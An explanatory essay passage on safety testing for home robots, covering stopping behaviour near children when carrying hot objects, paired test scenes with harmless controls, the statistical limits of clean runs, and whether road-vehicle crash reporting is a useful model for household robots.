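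How a robot should stop when a child runs towards it depends on what it is holding. If its gripper is empty, it can withdraw the arm and call the adult. If it is holding a hot pan, freezing could leave the pan near the child's head, so the robot should put it down on the nearest surface beyond her reach. The gripper should stay closed if the power fails.

| | Test | Result to record |
|---|---|---|
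| Objective | Vary the positions of a child-sized dummy and a warm pan | Smallest distance while carrying, and where the pan ends up |
| Ranking | Set up conflicts, such as a falling glass that the arm can catch only by swinging past the dummy | Which rule the robot breaks |
| Stopping rule | Move the dummy into the way at each stage, and cut the power | Where the pan and the arm come to rest |

Each test also needs a harmless version, such as the same table with a cold pan and no child. Otherwise, a robot unable to lift a pan would get a perfect score. *HazardArena* (2026) pairs its scenes this way, keeping the layout and the required movement the same.

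As with closed-course tests of cars, clean runs can't rule out rare failures. Even 300 of them would be consistent with a failure rate of almost 1%. The verified controller can enforce the distances every time, provided it receives correct data on where the child is and which object is hot.

### Whether traffic is a good model for homes

The case against using traffic as a model is that driving is one task and most of its harm comes from impacts, whereas a home robot may do hundreds of tasks and can cause harm by putting the wrong object in the wrong place. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather adds untrained users and emotional influence to the risks that current standards overlook. Families also disagree about acceptable risks, such as letting a child help at the stove, and no legislature has settled such disagreements.

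One reason to use road failures when specifying safety for other robots is that they are the best documented, because driverless fleets are large and crash reports are compulsory. For household robots controlled by general AI models, most of the published evidence comes from simulations and a few robot arms in laboratories. Many of the road failures also had causes that are not specific to roads. For example, Cruise's software misjudged the position of a person touching the car, and a kitchen robot could make the same mistake.

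Both arguments are sound but apply to different things. Crash rates per mile and safe following distances are no use in a kitchen, but it is useful anywhere to count failures per encounter, decide in advance how a robot should stop, and check whether a repair has worked. Compulsory reporting would be the easiest measure to copy, because it doesn't require agreement on how a kitchen robot should behave. Makers would report each injury and the number of hours their robots had worked.
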